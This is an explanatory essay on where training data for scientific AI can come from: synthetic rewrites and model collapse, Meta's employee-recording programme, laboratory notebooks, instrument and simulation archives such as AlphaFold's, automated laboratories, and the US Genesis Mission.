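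Results on individual tests may explain the surprising finding that rewrites could beat fresh text. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a description, fresh text was better at every model size. SynPro did best on tests of factual or common-sense questions, which its question-and-answer texts resemble. The rewriter had also learned from far more text than the student was given, and the faithfulness reward can only limit how much of that knowledge gets into the rewrites. Even if a fivefold gain held for the largest models, training sets growing 2.4-fold a year would use it up in less than two years.

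### What rewriting cannot add

Rewriting can make implied steps explicit, as in the conductivity calculation. Working through that calculation will also reveal the mistake if the battery paper claims a conductivity ten times higher than its measurements imply. But rewriting, like cleaning, can't supply a missing measurement, such as the density of a porous pellet.

A model that rewrites text can also add facts it learned in training, such as that porous pellets usually conduct poorly. These additions help a smaller model trained on less text. They help much less when a leading developer uses its best model to rewrite text for the next one, because both models learn from largely the same documents. A program that checks answers can supply information the rewriting model lacked, but few claims about materials can be checked this way.

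### Model collapse

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known warning about synthetic data in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a language model with 125 million parameters on encyclopaedia articles and had it generate a dataset of the same size. They then trained the next model on that output and repeated the process. The text got worse with each generation. By the ninth, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

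The main cause is that any finite sample misses rare things. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a particular way of preparing a ceramic, and a model generates a thousand documents at the same rate. There is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them will mention it. If none do, the next model can't learn about it, and neither can its successors. Losing unusual topics this way would be especially harmful for science.

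The result depends on strong assumptions. Each model learned mainly from the previous model's output, nobody checked or selected the text, and no new human writing was added. The decline was much smaller when every generation kept 10% of the original data.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied what happens when developers add synthetic data to the human data instead of replacing it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data each time makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so the tenth model has ten times the error of the first. Keeping all the earlier data makes the error grow as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ..., which never exceeds 1.65 times the first model's error. Experiments with small language models showed the same pattern.

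Despite this reply, synthetic data may still do harm. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues argued in *Strong Model Collapse* (2025) that even a small fixed share of flawed synthetic data can stop a model from improving as the dataset grows, because the amount of flawed data grows too. The risk therefore depends heavily on how accurate the synthetic text is. Rewriting is less risky than generating text from scratch because each rewrite starts from a human document. Yu and Xiong found that their rewrites kept most of the variety of the originals, though the wording was somewhat more predictable.

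### AI-written text on the web

Developers can choose how much synthetic data to make, but they have less control over how much AI-written text a web crawl collects. Graphite, a marketing firm, ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl and reported in 2025 that about half of new articles were mostly AI-written. The share had risen quickly after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and then levelled off. Ahrefs, which makes software for analysing websites, examined 900,000 new pages in April 2025 and found that 74% contained some AI-written text, but only 2.5% were entirely AI-written. The two studies counted different things, and detectors make mistakes, particularly with text that a person has edited.

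New pages are only a small part of the web. If its text grows by 10% a year and AI writes half of the new text, AI-written text will make up about an eighth of the total after three years. The share would be higher if old human pages kept disappearing. But Common Crawl keeps its old archives, and large developers have their own copies, so human text from before 2022 will remain available. Synthetic text is therefore mostly being added to human text rather than replacing it, which makes a collapse like the one in Shumailov's experiment unlikely.

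The more practical problem is that new crawls will contain less new information than their size suggests. A hundred AI-written articles that restate the same press release add little to it. Developers can filter out some of this material, but then the supply of fresh text grows even more slowly.

Scientific papers should be judged by whether their results are real rather than by whether AI helped write them. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues estimated in 2025, from sudden changes in vocabulary, that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. A paper whose authors used AI to improve their English still reports their own measurements, so it is as useful for training as any other. Invented results are harmful even if a person wrote every word of the paper, and a detector that checks only style can't identify them.

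## Recording people as they work

A recording of the analysis might show why the battery group left out three of its twenty pellets. For example, it could show the student opening photographs of the pellets, noticing cracks in three and deleting those rows from the spreadsheet. The finished spreadsheet has only the other seventeen rows and no record of the deletion.

Oderinwale gives an example from programming in *Automation’s appetite for human traces*. An engineer writes a program that tracks new apartment listings. It runs without errors but finds nothing, because the website has blocked it for sending too many requests. A model trained only on finished code may try one repair after another. A model trained on records of engineers at work could guess the cause, slow the requests down and check that listings start to arrive. Collecting more finished programs would not fill this gap in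 coverage.

### What a recording contains

The recording tool in *OpenCUA* (2025), an open project for training AI to operate computers, runs in the background on people's own machines. It captures mouse movements, key presses and video of the screen. It also saves the accessibility tree, a description of the screen's buttons, menus and text that programs supply for blind users' screen readers. Software can use the tree to tell that a click 400 pixels from the left edge was on "Delete row".

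Programmers leave more compact records, since version control stores their edits and a command line can keep a history of their commands. Recording work at a laboratory bench requires a camera, usually worn on the head so that it films what the hands are doing.

Records of actions often leave out the reasons for them. The student presses the same keys to delete three rows whether the pellets were cracked or the values were inconvenient. A notebook entry or a remark to a colleague may show which it was. Asking the student months later is less reliable because, as Oderinwale points out, even experts can only partly reconstruct their own judgement.

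### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In April 2026, Meta began installing software on its American employees' work computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional screenshots. The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking software on employees’ computers to capture mouse movements* reported that the programme, called the Model Capability Initiative, covered only a list of work applications and websites. The list included hundreds of sites, among them GitHub and Slack, according to RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work*, an academic's analysis.

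Meta wanted the data to train agents, AI systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) quotes an internal announcement that models were already good at research and coding but lacked basic skills such as choosing from dropdown menus, so the programme's stated aim was to teach models to operate software. Meta is a large AI company, so recordings of its engineers would also have shown a lot of AI research.

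Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thought recordings of employees would be better examples than recordings of contractors. In leaked audio quoted in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*, he told staff that models "learn from watching really smart people do things" and that Meta's employees were much more intelligent than the average contractor.

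Employees feared that the software would capture passwords, medical details and users' personal information. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, replied that nobody could opt out on a company laptop and that staff could avoid checking personal email there. In the same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. Some employees thought they were training their replacements, which is understandable because Bosworth had also written of a future in which agents "primarily do the work".

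Meta left out its European staff for legal reasons. According to Platformer, European privacy law and worker protections rule out this kind of tracking. The Next Web said more cautiously that Meta would need an explicit legal basis and perhaps each worker's consent.

By May, more than 1,600 employees had signed a petition against the programme, warning that the data might leak. RTÉ's *Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* reported that in June Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes and apply for exemptions. Meta also reduced the software's drain on laptop batteries. Later that month, a security notice showed that people across the company could open 45,000 tables of employee data, including private conversations and performance records. Meta said it had no sign of misuse but suspended the programme.

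In mid-September, Business Standard reported that the programme was still suspended and would be optional if it returned. Meta had not said whether it had trained any model on the recordings, so the largest known attempt to record office work has produced no public evidence of how useful such data is.

### Paid demonstrations and old files

Alexandr Wang, who co-founded the data company Scale AI, said in 2024 that no pool of valuable data for agents was "just sitting around anywhere", so developers pay people to create it, as OpenAI reportedly did with former investment bankers.

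RTÉ reports that Scale AI has more than 700,000 contributors with master's degrees or doctorates. Scale pays clinicians up to $120 an hour, and competitors reportedly pay medical fellows up to $450. At $120 an hour, a thousand experts working a full year of 1,800 hours each would cost $216 million, which a leading AI company could afford. But much of this work is writing questions and ranking models' answers, which records experts' opinions of a result but not necessarily the steps that led to it.

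OpenAI has also reportedly asked contractors, through a company called Handshake AI, to upload documents, slides, spreadsheets and code from past and present jobs. Most of these files are finished products, so they have the same gaps as a published paper. Code with its version history, or a document with tracked changes, shows more of how the work was done. The contractors may also not own the files, because a spreadsheet made at work usually belongs to the employer.

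### First-person video

Robot developers are most interested in head-camera video and have begun to collect it on a large scale. Ego4D, which Meta and a group of universities released in 2022, contains about 3,700 hours of video of everyday activities, recorded by more than 900 people. In November 2025, the start-up Build AI released Egocentric-10K, with 10,000 hours from about 2,000 factory workers.

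Public video of laboratory work is much scarcer. FineBio, a 2024 collection, contains 14.5 hours of video of 32 people carrying out mock biology experiments. At 1,800 working hours a year, the factory collection equals five to six years of one person's work, while FineBio equals less than two days.

### From a recording to training material

Software cuts a recording into steps, each pairing a picture of the screen with the action the person took next. If the picture is from the moment of a click, the pointer is already on the right button, so a model could succeed just by clicking wherever the pointer is. *OpenCUA* avoids this by going back to before the mouse began to move and using the last visually distinct picture.

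The next task is working out what the person was trying to do. *ShowUI-Aloha* (2026) describes software that records people's normal work and converts the clicks and key presses into a short, meaningful account. For the battery student, the account might read "remove the cracked pellets from the average". If the software guesses the wrong reason, a model trained on the account will learn a false explanation for a correct action.

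Someone also has to remove private material, such as a password in the keystrokes or a message in the corner of a screenshot. Software can do part of this work. For example, OpenAI released a model in April 2026 that finds and blanks out personal information. But strict filtering can also remove information that explains the research. If the student discussed the cracks with a colleague in a private chat, deleting the chat also deletes the reason for excluding the pellets.

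A developer can then use the recording as a demonstration, training a model to predict each action from what came before. The developer can also turn the recording into a scored task, as Oderinwale describes developers doing with workflows they have observed. The model would get the student's raw measurements and photographs, calculate the conductivity, and be scored on whether it excluded the cracked pellets and reached the right value. It could find a better method than the student's, but if the student made a mistake, the model would score higher by repeating it.

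In a third use, *Work2Skill* (2026) turned 350 recorded demonstrations into written instructions that agents can follow without seeing the recordings or being trained.

The web has millions of videos in which people demonstrate software, but they come without a log of keys and clicks. *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) recovered the missing actions with a model that compares consecutive screenshots. If a menu is closed in one picture and open in the next, the person probably clicked on it. This is easier than predicting what someone will do next, because the second picture shows the result. The method produced more than 53,000 sequences of actions.

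*VideoAgentTrek* (2025) measured the gain from a similar method. It extracted about 1.5 million steps from 39,000 tutorial videos and trained a small model on them before the usual training on demonstrations. The model's success rate on a standard set of computer tasks rose from a very low 9.3% to 15.8%, but the tasks involved everyday software rather than research.

### Laboratory notebooks and the author's doubts

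Scientists already keep notebooks as they work. A notebook mixes observations, doubts and plans, sometimes in a single sentence, and software that turns it into instructions can easily confuse them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe two such errors in *Notes2Skills*. In uncertainty laundering, an agent treats "I am not sure the second read is reliable" as an order to throw the data away. In directive loss, it treats "this part is invalid, truncate it" as only an opinion and keeps bad data.

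Their system labels each relevant statement as a fact, a judgement or a suggestion. A "fact" is anything the author stated without hedging, so it may be wrong. A fact can justify a strong action, such as cutting or discarding a recording, if the instrument data supports it. A judgement normally means keeping the file and flagging it for review, and a suggestion is only advice. Each instruction stays linked to the sentence it came from.

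Liu and colleagues tested the system on 48 files from three sessions with a nanopore, a tiny hole through which an instrument measures electric current. An agent had to decide whether to keep, flag, cut or discard each file, or change its detection threshold. Two annotators had used the notes and the signals to agree on the right answers. The table shows how many files each version handled correctly.

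| Version | First session, mostly uncertain notes (17 files) | Second session, signal lost at the end (22 files) | Third session, mostly firm statements (9 files) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list of actions with certainty labels | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Same list, with a rule enforcing the labels | 14 | 12 | 8 |
| Full system, labels checked by people | 15 | 22 | 7 |
| Full system, labels predicted by a model | 14 | 15 | 2 |

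The full system got 44 of the 48 files right, compared with 15 for the simple list, which shows that giving an agent the author's doubts does little unless something makes the agent respect them. The comparison is less impressive, though, because the published recall rates imply that 38 of the files needed flagging. A program that flagged every file would therefore have beaten both versions of the list, although it would have ignored every firm instruction.

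With labels from a model, the total fell to 31. The model found most of the real instructions, but in the last two sessions more than half of the statements it picked out were not instructions. So for now the method depends on experts reading the notes. Liu and colleagues do not claim that it recovers tacit knowledge the scientist never wrote down.

### Collecting scientists' judgements

AI assistants offer another way to capture judgement, because scientists keep telling them what to do next. *Metacognitive Steering* (Karpf, Reth and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset collected this way by Autopoiesis Sciences, which gives researchers an AI assistant for their own projects. The company saves the moments when a scientist steps in, for example to revise a hypothesis, point out a conflict in the evidence, question an assumption or change direction. It also records what scientists do without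 telling the assistant, such as how long they look at a result and which papers they open.

For each real intervention, a model wrote a counterpart about the same research with a different attitude, such as accepting a result the scientist had questioned. Karpf and colleagues ran both through Kimi 2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, and measured how its internal activity differed. They then added some of these differences to its activity while it worked, to push it towards exploring, working methodically or challenging its own conclusions. This changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights.

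Karpf and colleagues compared the adjusted model with the ordinary one on two research tasks. In one, the ordinary model settled early on a single approach, while the adjusted model kept returning to alternatives, studied one of them in depth and rejected it with reasons. Published papers rarely show researchers abandoning a hypothesis, so this result is encouraging. But two runs are very few, and they acknowledge that the comparison doesn't prove every conclusion correct.

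A research system built on the method also found eight security flaws in Linux's Bluetooth software, and an outside laboratory reproduced them. The result is useful, but measuring how much the scientists' data contributed to it would require repeating the search with a version of the system that lacks that data.

### Three hundred years of experience

Tom Davidson estimates in the Forethought essay on data bottlenecks that if 1,000 people in every job in the economy recorded their screens and wore head cameras, AI would have 300 years of experience of each job within four months. Four months of work by 1,000 people is 4,000 months, or about 333 years.

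At 1,800 hours a year, that is 600,000 hours of video for each job. Villalobos and colleagues counted video at 30 tokens a second, so this would be 65 billion tokens, about as many as in SciLaD's 11 million papers. Covering the roughly 1,000 jobs in the O*NET database would take a million people and produce 65 trillion tokens, more than the largest published training set. Paying each person an extra $20 an hour for permission to record them would cost $12 billion in total.

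Davidson's estimate makes the large assumptions that the whole world would cooperate and that AI could already learn from as few examples as a person does. Even then, 300 years of recordings would differ from 300 years of experience, because no single recording would last longer than four months. In *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed a neuroscientist who spends about six months acquiring and training rats and whose hand-built brain implants take another three months. Recordings of a thousand such scientists would show every stage of the work, but they would rarely show both a bad decision in the first month and its consequences in the tenth, which someone needs to see to learn which experiments are worth starting. Longer recordings would solve this, but there is no way to speed them up.

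Cameras also miss some of the work. Hou and colleagues interviewed twelve people who do hands-on research, some of whom make fuel capsules for nuclear fusion experiments. A capsule can feel right or wrong under a precision tool, and video doesn't record that feeling. Gloves or tools with force sensors might capture part of it. Some laboratories don't allow recording equipment. One fusion laboratory bans phones, laptops and paper notebooks to prevent contamination, and one neuroscientist keeps phones out of the experiment room because their signals may disturb the electrodes. A sealed camera that stores video without transmitting it might be acceptable in some of these places.

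The number of distinct jobs is a harder problem. O*NET puts biochemists and biophysicists into one entry, but a person who grows kidney cells can't simply take over from one who images proteins. Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks for AI research alone. At this level of detail, many jobs don't have 1,000 people to record. If only fifty people in the world do a job, recording all of them for four months gives less than 17 years of experience.

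Davidson accepts that highly specific roles would take longer, because AI would have to shadow the one person who does the job. But many jobs in research share tasks such as preparing solutions, fitting curves and checking whether an instrument has drifted. If AI can learn these shared skills from jobs that many people do, it will need far fewer recordings of the rarer ones.

### Why people and companies refuse

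Privacy and labour laws make recording slower and more expensive, but they don't forbid it everywhere. European data protection law lets workers find out what an employer collects about them and why. RTÉ argues that a tool like Meta's would count as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act, which regulates software for monitoring workers' performance. Meta could dispute that, since it promised not to use the data in performance reviews. Developers who rely on volunteers and on countries with weaker rules could still collect many recordings, though these might not represent the work of people who refuse to be recorded.

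Workers who object to being recorded are harder to win over with money when the purpose is to replace them. Experts who sell demonstrations by the hour have agreed to do so, whereas Meta at first gave its staff no choice about being recorded. Unwilling workers may also produce worse data, for instance by moving their most important discussions to places the software doesn't record.

Some companies avoid the problem by collecting data through their products. According to Oderinwale, Cursor, which makes a code editor, has trained its own coding models on records of how developers work in the editor. Users accept this more readily than surveillance by an employer, partly because they get a useful tool in return and partly because many never read the terms.

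Firms have their own reason to refuse. A battery manufacturer that lets an AI company learn its drying temperatures may soon find its competitors using the resulting model. For this reason, companies that sell AI to businesses often promise never to train on customers' data. Davidson offers two replies in the Forethought essay. The first is that the AI company could pay the manufacturer more than all its expected future profits, perhaps in shares of the AI company. It could afford this because a model trained on the data could create far more value across the economy than the manufacturer could ever earn alone. Davidson admits that some executives would still refuse because they want to run their own business, or would hold out for more.

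This argument works best for AI that is already very capable. Davidson is describing the period after AI has rapidly improved itself, and agrees that the gains from such a deal are much smaller today. So the argument doesn't show that firms will sell the data AI would need to become a capable engineer.

Davidson finds the second reply more convincing. The AI company could train a model on the manufacturer's data and let only the manufacturer use it, which would keep the manufacturer's secrets from its rivals. Once one firm in a competitive industry had such a model, its rivals would find it hard to do without one. Davidson guesses that AI would then learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year. However, the manufacturer would have to trust the AI company to keep the agreement, and the manufacturer's employees might still object.

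Exclusive models also lack the scale behind the 300-year estimate, because they can't learn from engineers at other firms. If the manufacturer has forty process engineers, four months of recording gives its model 13 years of experience. That could be enough for an AI that learns as efficiently as a person, but probably not for today's models.

AI research is the easiest science for AI companies to record, because their own staff do the research and the companies don't have to negotiate with anyone for the recordings. When a model fails at a step, they can ask their researchers to demonstrate it and test the result the same week. Even so, Meta's recording programme lasted only about two months before protests and a leak stopped it.

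## Measurements from instruments, simulations and automated laboratories

Scientific instruments produce far more data than people write. Particle colliders, X-ray sources and similar facilities already generate many petabytes (thousands of terabytes) a year, according to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence for science and engineering*, and planned upgrades will increase that at least tenfold. Most sciences are still short of training data, because a model that predicts a property needs labelled examples, which pair a measurement with the right answer. Someone has to find each answer, using the same method every time so that the examples are comparable.

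### Full archives and few labelled examples

A person's genome has about 3 billion letters. A sequencing machine usually reads each one about 30 times to correct reading errors, so one person yields about 90 billion letters of raw data. Only about 4 or 5 million places in the genome differ from the standard reference. Researchers can't tell from the sequence alone what any of these differences does to the body. They also need health records or laboratory tests from the same person.

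In particle physics, real data have no labels. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN produces up to a billion collisions a second, and each of its main detectors keeps only a tiny fraction of them. Nobody can look up which process occurred in a particular collision, so physicists train their software largely on simulated collisions, for which they chose the process in advance.

| Field | Size of the archives | Labelled examples |
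|---|---|---|
| Genomes and proteins | Tens of petabytes of raw DNA sequence | About 170,000 protein structures and 1,663 RNA structures |
| Astronomy | About 20 terabytes of images a night from the Rubin Observatory in Chile | About 900,000 galaxies sorted by volunteers; 15,000 possible planet signals sorted by experts |
| Particle physics | More than 1,000 petabytes of disk space at CERN | None from real collisions; 100 million simulated particle jets in one public set |
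| Weather and climate | Several petabytes in ERA5, a record of global weather since 1940 | About 57,000 snapshots, six hours apart, from 1979 to 2017 |

At smaller laboratories, the problem is instead that others can't interpret the files. SCSP, an American think tank, pointed out in 2024 that researchers get little money or credit for sharing data, and that shared files need a description of how each measurement was made. If the battery group shares a pellet's conductivity but not its temperature, nobody can safely compare the figure with another group's, because many solid electrolytes conduct several times better at 80°C than at room temperature.

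### AlphaFold and the protein archive

Protein structure is the best-known case in which there was enough scientific data to train AI. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Reading the sequence is cheap, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. Researchers often have to grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays through it and work out the positions of the atoms from the pattern the X-rays produce.

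Crystallographers set up the Protein Data Bank in 1971 to share their results, starting with seven structures. Journals later required researchers to deposit their structures as a condition of publishing, and the archive grew for five decades. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which largely solved the problem of predicting protein structures, on about 170,000 structures from the archive, according to *The perpetual motion machine of AI-generated data* (Listgarten, 2023). The commentary cites an estimate that regenerating the whole archive would cost about $20 billion, at an average of $100,000 per structure. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Common task method* puts the figure at $15 billion.

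This is a tiny dataset by the standards of text. If the proteins average 300 amino acids, the structures cover about 50 million positions, less than a thousandth of the number of tokens in SciLaD's collection of papers. AlphaFold 2 partly made up for this with unlabelled sequences, of which public databases hold about 250 million. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other, so the software can infer which parts of the chain lie close together by comparing the same protein across many species.

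DeepMind also built some geometry into the network, then used the trained model to predict shapes for about 350,000 sequences with no known structure. DeepMind trained a new version on the more confident predictions alongside the real structures. Listgarten does not regard this as creating data from nothing, since the sequences were real. Listgarten's general rule is that synthetic data helps only if someone can explain where the new information comes from.

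It is less clear how much of the archive was necessary. Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues, who rebuilt AlphaFold 2 as the open program OpenFold, reported in 2024 that training on 10,000 protein chains gave almost the same accuracy early in training as using the full set. A well-designed model can therefore need fewer examples, though DeepMind had the whole archive while it was designing AlphaFold 2.

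Listgarten gives three reasons for AlphaFold's success, and thinks very few scientific problems have all of them:

- The problem has a precise definition. The input is a sequence, and the output is a set of positions in space.
- Enough data already existed, because biologists had spent decades collecting it for other purposes.
- Researchers could test predictions objectively on proteins whose structures the model had not seen.

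For the last of these, biologists had run a contest called CASP since 1994. Entrants predict the shapes of proteins whose structures laboratories have found but not yet published, so the answers can't be in anyone's training data. The main score averages the percentages of amino acids placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, about the size of an atom. Percentages of 76, 92, 98 and 100, for example, give a score of 91.5. AlphaFold 2's median score in 2020 was 92.4, close to the accuracy of experiments.

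### Weather, cells and ceramics

Weather forecasting is a good counterexample to Listgarten's suggestion that protein structure was arguably the only problem in biology, and possibly in all of science, that DeepMind could have solved so well. The task is to predict the atmosphere's state a few hours or days ahead, and forecasts can soon be checked objectively against the actual weather.

DeepMind's GraphCast, which Remi Lam and colleagues described in 2023, learned from 39 years of the ERA5 weather dataset. Each snapshot contains 227 values, such as temperature and wind at different heights, for each of about a million points on the globe. The data were unusually complete because weather services had fed decades of readings from balloons, satellites and ground stations into a physical model, which filled the gaps between them. GraphCast beat the leading conventional forecast on 90% of the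 measures tested and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. Climate prediction has no such supply of examples, because there is only one Earth and a forecast for 2080 takes decades to check.

RNA also folds into complex shapes, and predicting them is a well-defined problem with a good test, but data are scarce. The 1,663 RNA structures known in 2022 were about a hundredth of the number of protein structures available for AlphaFold 2, and RNA predictions have remained much less accurate than those for proteins.

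Cell biology has plenty of measurements but few distinct experiments. In 2025, the company Tahoe Therapeutics released data on gene activity in 100 million cancer cells, from 50 cell lines treated with about 1,100 drugs. That makes about 55,000 combinations of cell line and drug, with about 1,800 cells each. Measuring more cells makes the average for a combination more precise, but provides no information about untested drugs. Humans have about 20,000 genes, so there are about 200 million possible experiments that switch off two of them, even in a single type of cell. The usual method of measuring gene activity also destroys the cell, so researchers can't measure the same one before and after treatment.

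In 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested how well several large models, trained on data from millions of cells, predicted the effects of altering two genes at once. None did better than adding together the effects of altering each gene alone. SCSP notes that a useful model of a cell would need to combine several kinds of data, including where the cell's parts are, how they move and what signals the cell receives from its neighbours.

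Building a dataset on how to make new ceramics is even harder. The Materials Project, a public database, had information on 155,000 materials at the end of 2023, according to Listgarten, but most of it comes from calculations of a finished crystal's properties, which don't show how to make the crystal. In 2019, Olga Kononova and colleagues used software to extract about 19,500 recipes for solid materials from papers. Wenhao Sun and Nicholas David tried to learn from such recipes and concluded in 2024 that the data were too sparse and uneven. The recipes mostly reflected what chemists were used to trying. It also isn't always clear whether a recipe worked, because a furnace may produce a powder that is only partly the intended material.

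### What simulations cost and where they go wrong

Where measurements are scarce, researchers can often calculate the values instead. In chemistry, they usually use density functional theory (DFT), which approximates how electrons arrange themselves around atoms. A model trained on many DFT calculations can then estimate values for a new material thousands of times faster than DFT can.

According to Listgarten, the Open Direct Air Capture 2023 dataset contains 38 million DFT calculations on 8,800 porous materials that might absorb carbon dioxide. In 2025, Meta and its academic partners released Open Molecules 2025, with more than 100 million calculations that took about 6 billion processor-hours, or about 60 processor-hours per calculation. At two cents per processor-hour, the dataset would have cost about $120 million, or $1.20 per calculation, compared with $100,000 for a protein structure.

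Larger systems take far more computation to simulate. In standard DFT, doubling the number of atoms multiplies the computation by about eight. For a turbulent flow, the computation needed to simulate every eddy grows roughly with the cube of the Reynolds number, which rises with the speed and size of the flow and falls with the fluid's viscosity. A flow with ten times the Reynolds number takes about a thousand times the computation, so nobody can simulate the air around a whole airliner in full detail.

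Engineers therefore use approximations, and a model trained on them learns their errors too. Common versions of DFT put silicon's band gap, the energy needed to free an electron to carry current, at about 0.6 electronvolts, but the measured value is 1.1. A model that learned these calculations perfectly would also predict 0.6, and training it on more calculations of the same kind would not change that. If the error is similar across many materials, researchers can correct it with a small set of real measurements. This is much harder when the simulation leaves out something that varies from case to case, such as cracks in a pellet.

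Climate models have this weakness. The OECD essay explains that clouds form at scales too fine for the models' grids, so scientists represent them with simplified formulas. A project in the United States is using machine learning to improve these formulas with observations and more detailed simulations. In Listgarten's terms, the observations supply the new information.

### Designs, chip layouts and factory sensors

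Engineering has large public collections of shapes. ABC, released in 2019, contains a million computer-aided design (CAD) models of mechanical parts. An AI model can learn from them what brackets and gears look like, but the files don't record the load a bracket had to carry or whether it broke. They also usually omit the steps the designer took. A 2021 collection from the software company Autodesk includes those steps for about 8,600 simple designs.

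Adding performance data to designs takes a lot of computing. DrivAerNet++, which Mohamed Elrefaie and colleagues at MIT released in 2024, pairs 8,000 car designs with simulations of the air flowing around them. The simulations took about 3 million processor-hours, or 375 per car. A model trained on this dataset can estimate a new shape's drag almost instantly, but it can't predict whether a factory could press the panels or whether the car would survive a crash.

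Chip layouts are entirely digital, and software can calculate their delays and power use, so data on chip design should be easier to obtain. However, manufacturers keep the detailed rules of their modern production processes secret and disclose them only under contract. In 2020, Google and the manufacturer SkyWater published a full set of rules for an old process. Researchers can use it to generate layouts freely, but only for chips about two decades behind the leading ones.

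Factories record enormous amounts of data, but most of it shows normal operation. A plant with 10,000 sensors, each read once a second, collects 315 billion readings a year. If its main compressor failed twice that year, a model has only two failures to learn from, and they may have had different causes. Operators rarely share even this data. Fault-detection researchers have relied for decades on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant published in 1993. It has 20 built-in faults, so every fault in the data has a known cause, which is seldom true of a real plant.

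### Laboratories that make the missing data

When an archive lacks the needed examples, researchers can run experiments to produce them. In an automated laboratory, a model proposes a batch of experiments, robots carry them out, instruments measure the results, and the model uses those results to choose the next batch. The software saves failures in the same format as successes, and developers can use the whole record to train later models. Renaissance Philanthropy quotes Mike Frumkin, founder of Google's applied science group, as valuing the ability to generate data above any fixed dataset, because researchers often discover only partway through that they were measuring the wrong thing.

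The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory makes ceramic powders, which is similar to the battery group's work. Nathan Szymanski and colleagues described it in 2023. The team chose compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. Software trained on published recipes suggested ingredients and a temperature, and robots mixed and heated the powders. A machine then measured how each sample scattered X-rays, and another program estimated how much of the sample was the intended compound. If it was less than half, the system picked a recipe likely to avoid the unwanted compounds that had appeared.

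The A-Lab tried 355 recipes in 17 days, and the team reported making 41 of its 58 targets. Only 37% of the recipes worked, so the laboratory also recorded more than 200 failures, most of which a human group would probably never have published.

The chemist Josh Leeman and colleagues disputed the results in 2024. They argued that the A-Lab had made no new materials, and that its software had often mistaken known compounds with less regularly arranged atoms for the intended ones. If they are right, some of the results recorded as successes were mislabelled, and a model trained on them would learn the mistakes.

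OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes an experiment that avoided this problem by choosing something easy to measure. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which builds robotic laboratories, made proteins in a liquid that contains the working parts of cells but no living cells. GPT-5 chose the ingredients for each mixture, and robots prepared it. The test protein glows green, so a brighter sample contains more of it. Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life sciences research, told Scientific American that designing the best experiment is normally "a hard-hard problem", because a good answer is hard to produce and hard to check.

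Over six rounds, the system tested about 36,000 mixtures, far more than a person could have prepared by hand, and the cost of making the protein fell by 40%, from $698 to $422 per gram. But the team optimised the recipe for one protein, so it may work less well for others. Most proteins also take longer to measure because, unlike this one, they don't glow.

Lila Sciences, an American start-up, makes much larger claims. Its chief technology officer, Beam (2026), wrote in *Scaling Autonomous Science to Build Scientific Superintelligence* that the company's platform and laboratories had produced "trillions of scientific reasoning and data tokens". Beam compared this with about 15 trillion tokens for the entire internet, but the 15 trillion figure is roughly the size of one Llama 3 training set. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the indexed web at 510 trillion tokens, so the comparison overstates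 the size of Lila's collection relative to the web by a factor of more than thirty.

The total is also a poor measure of how many experiments Lila has run. Lila Sciences' *LILA’s ADVANCED AI* counts every hypothesis, experimental design, result and interpretation that its model generates. If the full record of an experiment took 10,000 tokens, a trillion tokens would represent 100 million experiments, nearly 3,000 times as many as the mixtures OpenAI and Ginkgo tested. Most of Lila's tokens are therefore probably the model's own reasoning or bulk data such as DNA sequences. Reasoning that experiments have confirmed or refuted could be excellent training data, and it would include the changes of mind that papers leave out. Lila has not released the collection, so outsiders can't tell how much of it has been tested by experiment.

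### The Genesis Mission and other public programmes

The Protein Data Bank was built mostly with public money, and governments are now trying to repeat its success. The largest attempt is the Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025 and the US Department of Energy leads. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the mission aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, which would require growth of about 7% a year. *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) describes contributions from several federal agencies, and NASA joined in July 2026 (NASA, 2026).

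The programme funded 297 projects in its first year. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists twelve larger awards from October, worth $159 million in total. Some will mainly produce simulations or software, such as a digital copy of a fusion device and a system for designing radiation-resistant chips. One directly addresses a data shortage by funding a team led by the University of California San Diego to expand the database of RNA structures fivefold for training AI models.

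If the baseline is the 1,663 RNA structures known in 2022, a fivefold increase would add about 6,700. At $100,000 each, the estimated cost of a protein structure, these would cost $670 million, but the twelve awards average $13 million. The team will presumably use a much cheaper method, perhaps one that gives less detail about each molecule. Even after a fivefold increase, there would be only about a twentieth as many RNA structures as AlphaFold 2 had examples.

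Some scientists worry about where the mission's money comes from. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, told Zhang that he wanted to create an "Internet of Science" and rejected reports that his office was diverting funds from other research. Diverting funds could reduce the supply of data, because ordinary research grants pay for most of the measurements in public archives.

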